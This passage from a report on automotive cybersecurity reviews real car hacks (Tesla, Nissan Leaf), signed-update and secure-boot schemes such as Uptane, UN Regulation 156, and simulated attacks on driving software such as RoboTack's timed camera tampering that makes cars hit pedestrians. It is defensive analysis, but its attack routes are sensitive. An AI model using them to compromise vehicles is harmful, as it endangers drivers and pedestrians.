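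The same project included two attacks that needed no access to the car's software. An image shown to the camera turned on the wipers, and stickers on the road led Autopilot to steer into the oncoming lane. None of the experiments concerned pedestrians. In a reply published by Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla said that updates in 2017 and 2018 had fixed the main vulnerability before the team reported the steering work, and that no customer had ever been affected. In response to the sticker attack, Tesla said that a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so.

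### Bluetooth and the Nissan Leaf

Manufacturers often answer reports of a hacked infotainment system by saying that the driving functions are separate. Volkswagen did so after researchers used PerfektBlue, a group of Bluetooth flaws, to break into infotainment systems made for Mercedes, Volkswagen and Skoda cars. The software's supplier had patches ready in September 2024. Volkswagen said that intruders could not reach the steering, brakes or driver assistance, because these run on a different control unit with its own protection. heise online's *PerfektBlue* calls this assurance questionable, since many known attacks on cars began in the infotainment system. It also considers a real attack unlikely, because the attacker must be nearby and the victim must agree to pair with an unknown device.

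*Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* (Evdokimov and Motspan, 2025) describes an attack on a 2020 Leaf that supports the general doubt. Evdokimov and Motspan entered the infotainment system over Bluetooth while its pairing menu was open, then kept control over the internet through the car's mobile connection. Like Valasek and Miller, they had to take over a separate chip before they could send CAN messages freely. The Leaf's gateway filtered those messages but let a wide range of diagnostic ones through to several inner networks, including the one for driver assistance.

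One such message, sent to the driver-assistance unit, turned the steering wheel. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) reports that this worked while the car was moving. The other commands the researchers list operated the mirrors, locks, horn, wipers and lights, but none braked or accelerated the car. The steering command used a function already built into the unit, so it did not change the unit's software, including any part that dealt with pedestrians.

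The Leaf's driver-assistance unit was separate from its infotainment system, much as Volkswagen describes its own, but the separation failed because the filter between them let too much through. Volkswagen's filter may be stricter, but a carmaker's statement that the units are separate is weak evidence of security unless someone has tested what passes between them.

The researchers' company, PCAutomotive, reported the flaws in August 2023. Nissan confirmed them in January 2024 and began planning its response. When SecurityWeek asked in 2025, Nissan declined to disclose specific countermeasures, so outsiders can't easily tell how completely it has closed this route.

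Newer in-car networks may not be much better at rejecting forged messages. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven previously unknown flaws in the next-generation standards for communication between a car's computers. The flaws could let attackers take control of key driver-assistance functions. The standards' core rules for sending messages and handling errors also keep every known weakness of the older versions.

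### Diagnostic ports, workshops and physical access

All modern cars have a diagnostic port in the cabin, which gives mechanics some access to the internal networks. Using the port used to require sitting in the car, but the FBI warns that plug-in devices with their own mobile connection, such as the trackers some insurers supply, can open the port to remote attackers.

Dealers also add hardware. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* (2026) describes a Bluetooth device wired in under the dashboards of at least 2.2 million cars. All the devices used the same secret key, so researchers who worked it out could unlock any of these cars from about five yards away. They could also stop a parked car from starting, but could not affect one that was already running. The device's maker, Acrisure, released a fix on July 20, 2026. Owners have to install it through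 an app, but many don't know their car has the device.

A workshop offers an intruder access to cars and information about them. Mechanics may have a car to themselves for hours, along with tools that communicate with its control units. Evdokimov and Motspan learned the Leaf's commands by studying a workshop diagnostic kit, and Valasek and Miller took their engine-stopping message from a mechanic's tool. The FBI also warns that criminals could imitate the update process by sending owners a false recall email or posting them a USB drive with altered software.

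An attacker with physical access can also connect directly to one of the car's computers. In *Tesla Telematics Control Unit*, Plaskett and Hudson (2025) took full control of the telematics unit through a port on its casing. They did not go on to the driving computer or change how the car drove. The security company NCC Group, which published their work, rated the risk as medium because an attacker had to be physically present. Tesla acknowledged the report in March 2025, one day after receiving it, and by late April was sending out a software release that closed the port.

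Someone alone with a car has simpler ways to make it dangerous than altering its software, such as cutting a brake cable. But sabotaged brakes are likely to fail at the next stop, whoever is in front of the car, while altered driving software could leave everything normal until the car met a pedestrian. Physical access to one car can also help someone prepare a remote attack on others of the same model. Evdokimov and Motspan worked out much of their attack on a test bench they built from second-hand Leaf parts, some from a scrapyard in Budapest.

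### From controlling the computer to changing its decisions

The table shows how far each team got and what someone trying to lower pedestrian priority would still have had to do.

| Demonstration | Furthest point reached | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | CAN bus, with steering and brakes at low speed | Reaching and altering the obstacle-detection software |
| Tesla Model S, 2016 | Gateway and CAN bus | Reaching the Autopilot computer, then altering its software |
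| Tesla Model X, 2017 | Full control of the Autopilot computer | Finding and altering the parts that deal with people |
| Tesla Model S, 2019 | Steering, through the Autopilot computer | The same |
| Tesla telematics unit, 2025 | Full control of that unit | Getting from there to the driving computer, then altering its software |
| Nissan Leaf, 2025 | Steering, by a command to the driver-assistance unit | Taking over that unit and altering its software |
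| Unnamed manufacturer, 2025 | CAN bus, engine and transmission | Reaching any driver-assistance computer, then altering its software |

The Tesla work best shows how much an intruder still has to do after gaining full control. Tencent Keen Security Lab found that a single neural network handled most of the perception, from tracking cars and other objects to mapping the surroundings. The program managed its cameras and networks through one data structure that took up more than 400 megabytes of memory, and the researchers wrote that working out its parts was not easy. They concentrated on two functions, the wipers and lane recognition.

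Someone who wanted to make the car less careful around pedestrians would have had to find the part of the software that handled them and change it without damaging the rest. Because so many tasks shared one network, a clumsy change to its weights would probably have affected how the car recognized other cars, and a driver might soon have noticed. Tesla has since switched to an end-to-end design, so the 2019 findings are a poor guide to its current cars, though the switch is unlikely to have made the relevant weights easier to find.

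None of these teams tried to change how a car treats pedestrians, so their results don't show how hard that would be. An insider, or anyone with stolen source code, could skip most of the reverse engineering. An intruder who controls the driving computer's output, as the Tencent team did for steering, can override a decision without understanding how the software reached it.

The Tencent team altered a program while it was running, and such a change normally disappears when the computer restarts. A lasting change has to be in the stored software, where signature checks should catch it.

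## Signed updates and secure start-up

A lasting change to driving software has to pass two checks. The car should verify new software before installing it and verify the stored copy each time it starts. Both checks rely on digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a file came from the manufacturer and that nobody has altered it since. Researchers have bypassed these checks on Tesla cars more than once by exploiting weaknesses in the surrounding software and hardware, without having to break the mathematics behind the signatures.

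### From source code to a running car

An update begins as source code, settings and model weights. A computer called a build server translates the code into a form the car can run and packs everything into a single file, the image. It then computes the image's hash, a short number used to identify the file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. Anyone with the file can compute its hash, and there is no known practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

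The manufacturer signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that it should keep on a well-protected machine. Every car holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't produce them. The image and its signature then travel to the car by radio. The car computes the hash again from the image it received and uses the public key to check the signature against it, so it doesn't matter much whether the route is secure.

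RSA, one of the older signature methods, shows how two different keys can work together. The manufacturer computes

signature = hashᵈ mod n

and the car computes

recovered hash = signatureᵉ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The private key is d, and the public key consists of e and n. With toy values of n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, an image whose hash is 4 gets the signature 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. The car works out 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches the hash of the image it received, and accepts the update. In practice n has more than 600 digits. Working out d would mean splitting n into its two prime factors, and nobody has a practical way to do that for a number of this size.

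Suppose someone changes one of the model's millions of weights from 0.5000 to 0.5001. This flips at least one bit of the image, and even one flipped bit scrambles the whole hash. The SHA-256 hash of "hello", for instance, begins 2cf24dba. Flipping one bit turns the word into "Hello", whose hash begins 185f8db3. In the toy example, the altered image might have a hash of 5. The signature still yields 4, so the car rejects the image, and the intruder can't make a new signature without the private key.

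A signature check fails after any change to the signed image, so no one has to understand the weights for it to work. But it protects only what the manufacturer put in that image. If a car keeps its detection thresholds in a separate settings file, that file needs its own signature.

### Old versions with valid signatures

The signature on an old software release stays mathematically valid even after the manufacturer finds a fault in the release. After the Tempe crash, for example, Uber revised its software so that reclassifying a pedestrian no longer erased their tracking history. If an intruder had been able to reinstall the earlier version, it would still have carried a valid Uber signature, and the car would have become less careful around people without anyone writing malicious code.

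Uptane, a published standard for vehicle software updates, recommends a release counter to prevent an intruder from installing older software. The number rises with each release, and the car refuses any image with a lower number than its current version. An intruder might instead try to keep a car on its current version by hiding a newer one. Uptane guards against this with expiry dates on its signed messages, so a car that keeps receiving the same old message will eventually reject it. The car needs a trustworthy clock to check those dates, and the standard requires one.

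Protection against old versions can get in the way of recovery. If an update fails halfway, UN rules require that the car can either restore the previous version or enter a safe state. But if the stored counter has already risen, the car may reject the last working version. One solution is to raise the counter only after the new version has started properly.

### Checks at every start

Someone can bypass the update process by opening a computer and rewriting its storage directly. Secure start-up is meant to catch this. When the processor powers on, it first runs a small program that the chip's maker fixed permanently in the hardware. That program uses a public key, or the hash of one, also fixed in the chip, to verify the program that loads the operating system. The loader verifies the operating system, which then verifies the driving software and its model weights. If a check fails, the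 computer should either run a verified copy instead of the altered software or keep the car parked.

Nothing verifies the first program in the chain, so it has to be stored where it can't be rewritten. Otherwise, an intruder could replace it with one that approves any software that follows. The chain also has to include the neural network's weights. A computer that verifies its operating system but not the weights could start up normally with an altered model. A check at start-up can't detect changes that someone makes in memory afterwards.

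### How Uptane divides the keys

If one key signs every update, anyone who steals it can issue software to the whole fleet. Uptane spreads this authority across two servers and several keys, which is meant to force an intruder to break into at least two parts of the system.

The image repository holds the software and signed descriptions of it. People at the manufacturer and its suppliers control it and change it fairly rarely, so they can keep its most important keys offline. The director repository automatically selects which images each car should install and signs these instructions on demand, so its keys have to be on a connected machine, where they are easier to steal.

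The car's main update computer fetches descriptions of an image from both servers and installs the image only if the descriptions agree on its length and hashes. An attacker who controlled only the director therefore couldn't make a car install software that the image repository hadn't signed. The release counter and a list of compatible hardware further limit which signed software the attacker could choose. Controlling only the image repository would let an attacker publish a malicious image but not instruct any car to install it.

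Each server has four signing roles with separate keys.

| Role | What it signs | What this guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid public keys for all four roles | Continued use of a stolen key, since a new list can revoke it |
| Targets | The name, size and hashes of each image | Altered or invented software |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current Targets files | Combinations of genuine images that don't work together |
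| Timestamp | The version and hash of the latest Snapshot file | Hiding a newer release from the car |

A role can also require several signatures. Suppose three people each hold a key, any two must sign, and each key has a 1% chance of theft in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%, against 1% for a single key. The improvement depends heavily on independence. If all three people keep their keys on laptops that the same administrator manages, one break-in could yield all three. The same goes for the two servers. Uptane assumes that an intruder may control either one but not both, and a manufacturer that runs them from the same administrator accounts gives up much of that protection.

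Smaller control units may lack the computing power for the full procedure, so Uptane allows them a partial one. They check the director's signed list but don't compare it with the image repository's, relying on the main update computer for the rest. An intruder who controlled both that computer and the director's keys could therefore install false firmware on them. The standard recommends the full check for any unit capable of it, and a driving computer has ample power.

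### What the rules require

Regulation No. 156 (UN, 2021) makes secure updating a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. Manufacturers must protect the authenticity and integrity of updates to "reasonably prevent" their compromise, but they can choose the method. They must also protect updates before the update process starts, and protect the system that delivers them.

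The regulation counts a change to configuration parameters as a software update, so it covers changes to a detection threshold. It defines software as digital data and instructions, which on a plain reading includes model weights. This definition is clearer than the threat list in Regulation No. 155.

For each update, the manufacturer has to record its purpose, which functions it may affect, whether any of those are subject to type approval, and that it passed testing. For approved systems that carry a software identification number, it must also keep a register of versions, with hashes or similar values, that authorities can audit. Drivers must be able to learn what an update changes before the car installs it. These records would help an investigator work out which version a car should have had on a given day. They would help less against tampering inside the company, because the register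 would list the tampered release's hash as the correct one.

An inspector can read the identification number through the car's diagnostic port, and the manufacturer must protect it from unauthorised changes. According to a UN (2026) notice, amendments to the regulation became binding on June 4, 2026. The amendments revise the rules on these numbers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025).

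Approval depends largely on paperwork and interviews. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK's vehicle approval agency (VCA), describes the regulation as audit-based and very different from conventional ones. Manufacturers submit their management systems for assessment, and the agency interviews the people involved. The regulation also requires a test of a sample vehicle to confirm that the documented measures are present. A signature check can pass this test and still contain a subtle flaw.

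In the EU, the rules began to apply to some new vehicle types in July 2022. Since July 2026 they have also covered new complete vehicles whose makers send updates that affect approved features. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind the UN regulations, so those regulations don't bind robotaxi companies operating there.

ISO 24089, *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* (2023), is the closest matching industry standard, according to the VCA. It sets requirements for the organisation, the individual project, the servers, the vehicle, the update package and the campaign that distributes it. The final draft, circulated in 2022, calls for quality, safety and cybersecurity management, and for an audit of whether the organisation follows its own processes. It prescribes no particular technology, so a company can follow it without using Uptane.

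ISO 24089 also excludes the development of the vehicle's functions. It covers how a company assembles and delivers a new version of its pedestrian detector, but other standards cover whether the new version detects pedestrians as well as the old one. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) notes that an April 2026 proposal to revise the guidance on Regulation No. 156 cites ISO 24089 as support. That guidance is not mandatory.

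### How Tesla's checks have failed

When Keen Security Lab installed its own firmware on a Model S gateway in 2016, the car checked the new files only with a checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents that reveals accidental damage. Computing it requires no secret, so anyone who alters a file can produce a new checksum to match.

Tesla introduced code signing within ten days of the team's report. According to Nie and colleagues, the control units were too small to verify signatures easily, so the gateway checked the signature on the updating program, which then checked the firmware for each unit in turn. Tesla could add this quickly to cars already on the road, but every control unit that couldn't verify signatures itself depended on the gateway for protection. The same team got past the gateway's check in 2017.

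Six years later, David Berard and Vincent Dehors of the security company Synacktiv demonstrated a different way past the gateway's check, on a Model 3 at the March 2023 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Vancouver. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2023-32156, came from poor handling of errors during an update. In *Unlocking the Drive*, they class it as a gap between the moment a computer checks a file and the moment it uses that file. The signature method was sound, but the gateway could install something other than what it had approved.

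An attacker first had to control the infotainment system, which the two researchers did from nearby over Bluetooth, using two other flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 Gateway Firmware Signature Validation Bypass Vulnerability* (2023), an advisory from the contest's organiser, rates the severity of the gateway flaw at 9.0 out of 10.

The gateway's start-up protection didn't help because its chip had no secure start-up in hardware. The first program to run verified the software that followed, but nothing verified that first program, and the gateway's own update process could replace it. Getting past one signature check therefore gave the researchers both control of the start-up chain and unrestricted access to the car's main CAN buses. They did not report altering the Autopilot computer.

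Berard and Dehors thought the gateway's software looked heavily audited and carefully written, so neglect alone doesn't explain the flaw. Tesla had also given them test units and the keys to log in to them, which most intruders would lack. Tesla fixed the flaw in its 2023.12 release. The gateway now deletes any file that fails the check, and the list of files in an update is signed too. But an update can't add a missing hardware feature to a chip, so cars with that gateway still depend on software for the first step of the chain.

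The third failure involved the driving computer itself. In December 2023, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin presented an attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer at the 37th Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference. It was a hardware fault attack, in which someone with physical access to the computer disturbs its electronics so that the processor makes a mistake. Every software check works only if the processor carries out its instructions correctly, and under this kind of attack it may not.

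Halfacree reports in *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers* that the group gained full administrative control of the computer. They could extract program code, user data and cryptographic keys, including the unique key the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. They did not describe any change to how the car drove. They justified the work partly by arguing that outsiders investigating crashes need data that Tesla's protections keep them from accessing.

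None of this gave the researchers the key that signs Tesla's updates. A car needs only the public half of that key to verify a signature, so taking the car apart can't reveal the private half. Someone with the extracted key might impersonate one Autopilot computer but couldn't issue software to others. The more lasting risk is that a copy of the code and models would help someone work out which parts deal with people, which the Keen team had found laborious.

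Owners also have a motive for this kind of attack. Months earlier, the same group had shown an attack on another Tesla processor that could let people copy a car's internal identity. Copying it would make independent repairs easier, but it could also unlock features the owner hadn't paid for. According to Halfacree, Tesla quickly resolved the problem.

### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved a file, but not that the software is safe, or even that the signer knew what was in it.

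The simplest failure is theft of the signing key. Cars would accept the thief's software as if it were the manufacturer's, and the company might not learn of the theft until that software was found. It could then revoke the key, but only on cars that were online to receive the message.

A developer who can change the source code could raise the detection threshold for pedestrians and describe this as a way to reduce needless braking. The altered code would then pass through the normal process and receive a genuine signature, so an insider may not need to steal anything. A second engineer's review should make this harder, though the reviewer may well accept a plausible reason for a small change in a number. Suppliers pose a similar difficulty because Uptane lets a manufacturer delegate the signing of a part's firmware to the company that makes it. A dishonest or coerced supplier could sign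 a weakened version, which is one reason governments worry about where parts come from.

Reviewing source code does not protect against a compromised build server, because the malicious change enters after the review. In 2020, intruders in the build system of SolarWinds, a US maker of network management software, hid malicious code in updates that the company signed and sent to about 18,000 customers. The Uptane standard explicitly excludes compromised build systems and malware inside a trusted package. It suggests combining the standard with tools such as in-toto, which records and signs each step between the source code and the finished package.

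Faulty updates can also reach cars through honest mistakes. On November 13, 2023, the electric vehicle maker Rivian began sending out a routine update, version 2023.42, and some owners' infotainment screens went blank. Electrek reported in *Rivian software update bricks infotainment system, fix not obvious* that Wassym Bensaid, the company's head of software, told owners a "fat finger" error had sent out the wrong build with the wrong security certificates. A certificate is a signed file that identifies a public key's owner. The intended build had been tested in several rounds with a smaller group of users, but the one Rivian sent had not.

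Rivian withdrew the update within hours, according to InsideEVs. By then the update had disabled most infotainment features in about 3% of the company's consumer vehicles, Bensaid told Electrek. Rivian first expected to repair the cars physically, but 404 Media later noted that this was unnecessary, and the company sent the fix wirelessly.

It may have been lucky that the certificates were wrong, because they apparently stopped the installation partway and left an obvious sign, a blank screen. If an employee had picked an untested build with the right certificates, the cars would probably have installed it normally. If that build had contained an unfinished pedestrian detector, the fault could have gone unnoticed until a car nearly hit someone at a crossing.

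### Ways to catch a bad release

Requiring several signers is the most direct defence against a stolen key or a single dishonest employee. It could also stop a mistake like Rivian's if one signer is the test team and it signs only the hash of the build it tested, because a different build would have a different hash and lack that signature. But signers see only a hash and a test report, not the behaviour of millions of weights. If the image was tampered with on the build server and the tests don't reveal it, all the signers will sign the compromised file in good faith.

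Reproducible builds are meant to reveal tampering during the build process. Two teams build the image separately from the same source code, on machines with different administrators. If every step is repeatable, the two images will have the same hash, and a mismatch shows that something interfered with one of them. To go unnoticed, an intruder has to compromise both machines in the same way. The method doesn't detect a malicious change in the source code, since both teams would include it in their builds.

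Trained models are also much harder to reproduce than code. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations matters. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Training spreads the sums over many processors, which may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences grow over millions of steps. Two untampered training runs will therefore usually produce different weights. A second team can confirm that the build server packed the approved weights unchanged, but it can't readily confirm that those weights came from the approved data and training code. Making the processors work in a fixed order can help, though it slows training somewhat, and repeating a large training run just to check it would be expensive.

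A public release log would make secret releases harder. The manufacturer would enter the hash of every release in a list that anyone can read and nobody can edit undetected, and cars would refuse software that wasn't on the list. An attacker with a stolen signing key would have to list the malicious release publicly before any car would accept it. This would be especially useful against an update meant for only a few cars, which outsiders might otherwise never notice. Web browsers already use similar logs to expose falsely issued website certificates.

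The log works only if someone checks it against the company's own record of what it meant to release. Its hashes would show that a release exists but not what it does, so an insider's change to an official update would look like any other entry. Manufacturers may also not want to reveal how often they patch their cars. The register that Regulation No. 156 requires is a partial substitute, but only authorities can inspect it.

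The last option is to send each update to a small part of the fleet first. A staged rollout limits the number of cars affected by a fault, whether it came from a thief, an insider or a mistake. Rivian's experience suggests that this works well for obvious failures, since owners complained before most vehicles had installed the faulty update.

It is much weaker against a fault that seldom shows. Suppose a robotaxi company sends an update to 50 cars, each making 20 trips a day, and waits a week before releasing it to the rest. Those cars will make 7,000 trips. If the update contains a fault that appears once in 17,000 trips, the chance of seeing it even once is

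1 − (1 − 1/17,000)^7,000 ≈ 34%

and someone still has to recognise it as a fault. Waiting ten weeks would raise the chance to about 98%, but for those ten weeks the rest of the fleet would keep running the old software, which is a bad trade if the update fixes a flaw that puts pedestrians at risk.

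## Interference with software while it runs, and the checks against it

Signature checks happen before installation and at start-up. A malicious program that gets onto the driving computer and runs after that can change what the car perceives or does without altering any stored file. In simulated tests on Baidu's Apollo software, well-timed interference with the camera images made the car crash in most runs, and pedestrians were much easier targets than vehicles. Most of the checks that could catch such a program are still research prototypes. The most promising safeguard is a separate system that can brake without relying on the main software.

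### What a malicious program could change

Apollo and Autoware each run as modules, separate programs for tasks such as reading the lidar, detecting objects and planning a path. Each module publishes its results as messages, and software called middleware delivers them to the modules that subscribe to them. In *AVGuardian*, Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues counted 60 to 80 types of message in these two platforms, some with dozens of fields.

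A malicious program could interfere at several points:

- Altered camera images could hide a person from the detector.
- A false object list could leave the person out or place them on the pavement, even if the detector had worked perfectly.
- Changed settings could raise the detection threshold or shrink the planner's penalty for passing close.
- Delayed messages could make the planner work from a pedestrian's old position.
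- A forged command could override the planner's decision to brake.

Tsai and Hariri, in *Intelligent Obstacle Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles Under Security Threats*, rated nine attacks of this sort on the 10-point scale security specialists use for software flaws. Tampering with the detection threshold scored highest, at 9.0, while changing the planner's cost weights scored 5.3. Part of the gap comes from their assumption that an attacker needs high privileges to change the weights but none to change the threshold. The scores would be closer for a car that protects both settings equally.

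### RoboTack

RoboTack is malware that Jha and colleagues built in 2020 to test Apollo 5.0. They assumed that the attacker had the software's source code and could read and alter the live images from one camera. Other researchers had already taken over the unencrypted, unsigned traffic of a stand-alone automotive camera, but Jha's team deliberately did not specify how an attacker would gain this access in a working car. They also assumed that encryption protected the CAN bus, so the malware could not forge braking commands.

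The malware used camera images to identify the nearest vehicle or pedestrian. A small neural network estimated how much stopping room the car would have left if the interference began at that moment. When the estimate was low enough, the malware altered the images for roughly one to four seconds, so that the vehicle or person seemed to vanish, leave the car's lane or move into it.

The team ran about 2,000 simulations on a virtual copy of a street in Sunnyvale, California. The car had two cameras and a lidar, and normally drove at 45 km/h.

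| Situation | False impression | Runs | Emergency braking | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing the road | Leaves the lane | 138 | 97.8% | 84.1% |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | Vanishes | 144 | 94.4% | 82.6% |
| Slower vehicle ahead | Vanishes | 101 | 53.5% | 31.7% |
| Slower vehicle ahead | Leaves the lane | 185 | 37.3% | 17.3% |
| Parked vehicle | Enters the lane | 148 | 94.6% | Not applicable |
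| Pedestrian at the roadside | Enters the lane | 135 | 78.5% | Not applicable |
| Random traffic | Random interference | 131 | 2.3% | 0% |

The malware caused crashes in 52.6% of the runs with a real obstacle in the car's lane (299 of 568). Jha and colleagues report success rates of 84.1% against pedestrians and 31.7% against vehicles, but each figure is the better of two results. Pooling the runs gives 83.3% for pedestrians (235 of 282) and 22.4% for vehicles (64 of 286), a wider gap than in the published figures.

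Random interference caused no crashes, but those runs used a different traffic scenario, so the comparison isn't ideal. The team also repeated the main scenarios with the same kinds of false impression, starting at random moments, and only 5.1% of runs (29 of 568) ended in crashes. Most of the malware's effect therefore came from choosing the right moment. When the crossing pedestrian seemed to leave the lane, for example, the crash rate was 3.5% with random timing and 84.1% with chosen timing.

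### Why pedestrians were easier targets

Apollo's lidar software recognised vehicles at distances where it still missed pedestrians. When the camera detected a person but the lidar did not, Apollo delayed adding that person to its object list. The malware therefore typically altered only 14 camera frames in a row to make a pedestrian vanish, compared with 48 for a vehicle. At 15 frames a second, 14 frames take 0.9 seconds and 48 take 3.2. A car at 45 km/h travels almost 12 metres in the shorter time.

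Differences between the scenarios may also explain some of the gap. The car approached the crossing pedestrian at close to its full speed, but it closed more slowly on the vehicle ahead, which was moving in the same direction at 25 km/h. The slower approach gave the software more time to recover.

The crash figures may overstate how often the car would crash on a real road. The simulator halted when the car came within 4 metres of an object, so the researchers counted a crash whenever the car's safety margin fell below 4 metres. They calculated that margin assuming comfortable braking, but the car attempted emergency braking in every run they counted as a crash, so some of those runs might have ended as near misses.

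The simulated car also had no radar, which might have detected the hidden obstacle. Apollo 5.0 is at least six years old, and newer detectors may recognise pedestrians from farther away. The biggest gap is that the attacker could already alter the camera images when the experiment began, so the results don't show how hard it would be to gain that access.

### Random errors and chosen ones

Several of the same researchers had already shown how much timing matters. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) ran Apollo 3.0 and NVIDIA's DriveAV in simulation and corrupted values such as an object's label or the throttle command to see whether the car stayed safe.

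Researchers injected 5,000 random faults over several weeks, and none created a safety hazard. New sensor data arrived several times a second, so correct values soon replaced wrong ones. Filters smoothed out brief errors, and the car usually had enough room to absorb a mistake.

The team then used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how a change in one variable affects the others, to find faults that would turn a safe situation into an unsafe one. Simulating all 98,400 candidate faults would have taken 615 days. Using the network, the team identified 561 in under four hours, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard when simulated in Apollo. About 95% of the hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian, and the rest were lane violations. That share depends partly on what the simulated drives contained.

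The dangerous faults occurred in only 68 of 7,200 scenes. In one drive, the critical moments were when the software first detected a pedestrian and when the car started to brake. A single wrong value at such a moment could be dangerous. The weeks of random faults therefore showed little about what an attacker who could choose the moment might do.

NVIDIA's software performed better than Apollo when the researchers deleted obstacles from the list of objects. It had a separate neural network that identified clear road, so it could still avoid an occupied space after the object there was deleted.

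### Tests on newer software

Attacks on more recent software have also worked in simulation, but none of those described here repeats RoboTack's pedestrian tests. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that works with more than 250 car models. The researchers assumed a malicious update had given them access, then altered the camera images so that the car misjudged its distance from the vehicle ahead. The attack succeeded in every run across four high-risk scenarios when the simulation had no other safeguards. Adding a simulated driver and automatic emergency braking reduced its success rate to 82.6%, but stopped every attack that used random alterations.

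In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues interfered with the timing of sensor data instead of its content. They controlled one module in Autoware's network and used it to pass off old lidar data as new. In one simulation, the car did not detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed.

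Shahriar and colleagues also tested delays on recorded street scenes. Delaying the lidar by one frame cut the pedestrian detection score of BEVFusion, a model that Autoware uses, from 88.1 to 57.2 out of 100. The score depends on accurate position as well as detection, so some of the drop came from people the model detected but put in the wrong place. The researchers did not test a physical car, and they note that an attacker would need detailed knowledge of its sensors and network.

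False data can also come from another vehicle, if cars share what their sensors detect. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), one simulated car sent slightly wrong position data to another, which braked needlessly on 9 of 12 roads. The attacker needed no access to the receiving car's software. In the study's worst case, a car was still moving at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left before a collision.

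### Comparing sensors

A car with several kinds of sensor can compare their readings. If the camera images show a clear road but the lidar detects something the size of a person 20 metres ahead, the car can slow down until the readings match. This helps against an attacker who controls only one sensor, but how well it works depends largely on what the software does when the readings conflict.

Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss a pedestrian 5% of the time, independently of each other. A car that reacts only when both detect someone will miss 9.75% of pedestrians (1 − 0.95²), while one that reacts when either does will miss 0.25% (0.05²). Suppose each sensor also reports a person who isn't there in 1% of frames, again independently. Reacting to either sensor then produces false alarms in about 2% of frames, compared with 0.01% when both are required. Apollo delayed registering people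 whom only the camera had detected, which favoured avoiding false alarms over avoiding misses, and RoboTack exploited that delay.

The comparison also fails if the software matches data from different moments. Driving software usually pairs camera and lidar data by the timestamp on each message, and Shahriar and colleagues exploited this. They recommend signed timestamps from protected hardware clocks and sequence numbers that reveal repeated messages.

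### Limiting what each module can do

Under the principle of least privilege, each module gets only the access its task requires, which limits the damage an intruder can do by taking over one module. Hong and colleagues found 581 violations of this principle in Apollo 5.0. In 520 of them, a module received a message field it never used, and these made up 69% of all the fields that modules received. In the other 61, a module could change a value it only needed to pass on, and these made up 30% of the fields that modules published.

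To show why this mattered, the researchers assumed that an attacker had full control of one module. They thought the most likely targets were the modules that handle devices such as the GPS receiver and the lidar, because Apollo's developers had fixed many programming errors in them. In Apollo's own simulator, a compromised positioning module made an obstacle ahead seem to be in another lane, and the car hit it. In a separate test, a compromised lidar module hid obstacles from the car, which also caused a collision.

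Baidu confirmed that the attacks were valid under the researchers' assumptions. Its developers said the excess access probably arose because they wanted a common message format so that outsiders could easily contribute code.

Hong and colleagues' solution, which works in the middleware, blanks out fields that the receiving module doesn't use and has the original source sign any value that other modules should only pass on. This lengthened the average decision cycle from 110 to 118 milliseconds. A car at 45 km/h travels 10 centimetres in the extra 8 milliseconds, which seems a small drawback. But the detector must be able to publish a list of objects, so permissions can't stop a compromised detector from leaving out a pedestrian.

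Permissions also have to be switched on. *Modern Middlewares for Automated Vehicles* (2024) explains that ROS 2, the middleware that Autoware uses, supports access control, but every participant needs its own configuration files. Shahriar and colleagues report that Autoware commonly runs without these protections. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes research from 2022 that found three design flaws in the secured version of ROS 2. A participant could use these flaws to keep access without authorisation.

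### Detecting an intruder

Intrusion detection looks for signs that something is interfering with the system. Shahriar and colleagues built a detector that learned how closely camera and lidar data normally match. They scored it by the chance that it would rate a random sample of tampered data as more suspicious than a random normal one, so a perfect detector would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5. On two sets of street recordings, it scored 0.97 and 0.99 when the attack delayed data by a constant amount, but 0.92 and 0.88 when the delays varied at random.

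Such scores can still mean many false alarms, because a car has to run the check constantly and real attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive for 10 hours a day and run one check per second, for a total of 36 million checks a day. If one check in 100,000 raised a false alarm, the fleet would have 360 a day. An emergency stop each time would be dangerous, so Shahriar and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as slowing down and leaving more space.

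Small tests can also make a detector look better than it is. The defence in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* detected the attack in all 22 simulated runs, but a detector that missed one attack in ten on average would still have about a 10% chance of catching all 22.

Recognising the type of attack could help a car choose a suitable response. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tried five types of attack on small vehicles that followed a track by camera. They recorded how far the steering strayed, how much extra computing each attack caused and whether the frame rate fell.

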